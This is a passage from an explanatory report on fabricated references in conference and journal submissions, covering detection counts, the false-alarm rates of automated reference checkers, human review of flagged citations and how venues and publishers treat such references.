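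The ICLR figure comes from Li and colleagues, the ACL figure from Badalova and Mayr, and the rest from Stringhini and Blackburn. ACL also published a statement on desk-rejecting papers with hallucinated references. The preprint site arXiv has gone further and will ban researchers who use such references, according to a *Nature* news headline that Badalova and Mayr cite.

One fabricated reference may be enough to get a paper rejected. The 647 ICLR submissions contributed 807 of the references that Li and colleagues collected, so at least 487 submissions contributed just one. But the organisers may not have listed every fabrication they found.

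No checker tested so far is accurate enough to make such decisions alone. Suppose an honest paper has 42 good references, the average that Sakai and colleagues found, and a checker wrongly flags 2.6% of good references, as Hallucinator did on the NeurIPS papers. The chance of at least one false flag is

1 − (1 − 0.026)⁴² ≈ 67%

To flag fewer than 1% of honest papers, a checker could wrongly flag only about one good reference in 4,200. This assumes that false alarms are independent, although in practice they probably cluster in papers with unusual formatting.

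Conferences therefore have people check the flags. Tong and colleagues write that ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2026 both passed flagged references to human reviewers, and that ICLR reported a significant false alarm rate. For ACSAC and ICWSM, Stringhini and Blackburn looked up every flagged reference on Google Scholar. They found this quick, and sorted through the 172 flags from the NeurIPS papers in minutes. The much larger hand check by Xu and colleagues took 16 people about a month.

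Human review protects honest authors from false alarms, but it doesn't catch fabrications that the software misses, because people check only the references it flags. If the software is more likely to miss fabrications with real titles, authors who submit them are also more likely to escape the penalty.

Reviewers also need a rule for real works cited with wrong details. Kim and colleagues point out that venues have not agreed on one, and that the choice can change which checker ranks first. A strict rule could punish people for errors they did not make. For example, 16 papers cited AugMix under a wrong title that was probably copied from OpenReview.

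Opinions also differ on whether a fabricated reference is misconduct. Stringhini and Blackburn argue that it always is, however it got into the paper, but publishers have been more cautious. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*) that it returns papers with concerning references to their authors, and usually rejects a paper if such references make up more than a small proportion of its citations. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at PLOS, said PLOS does not automatically treat fabricated references as misconduct, because misconduct requires intent and the author's institution has to decide whether there was any.
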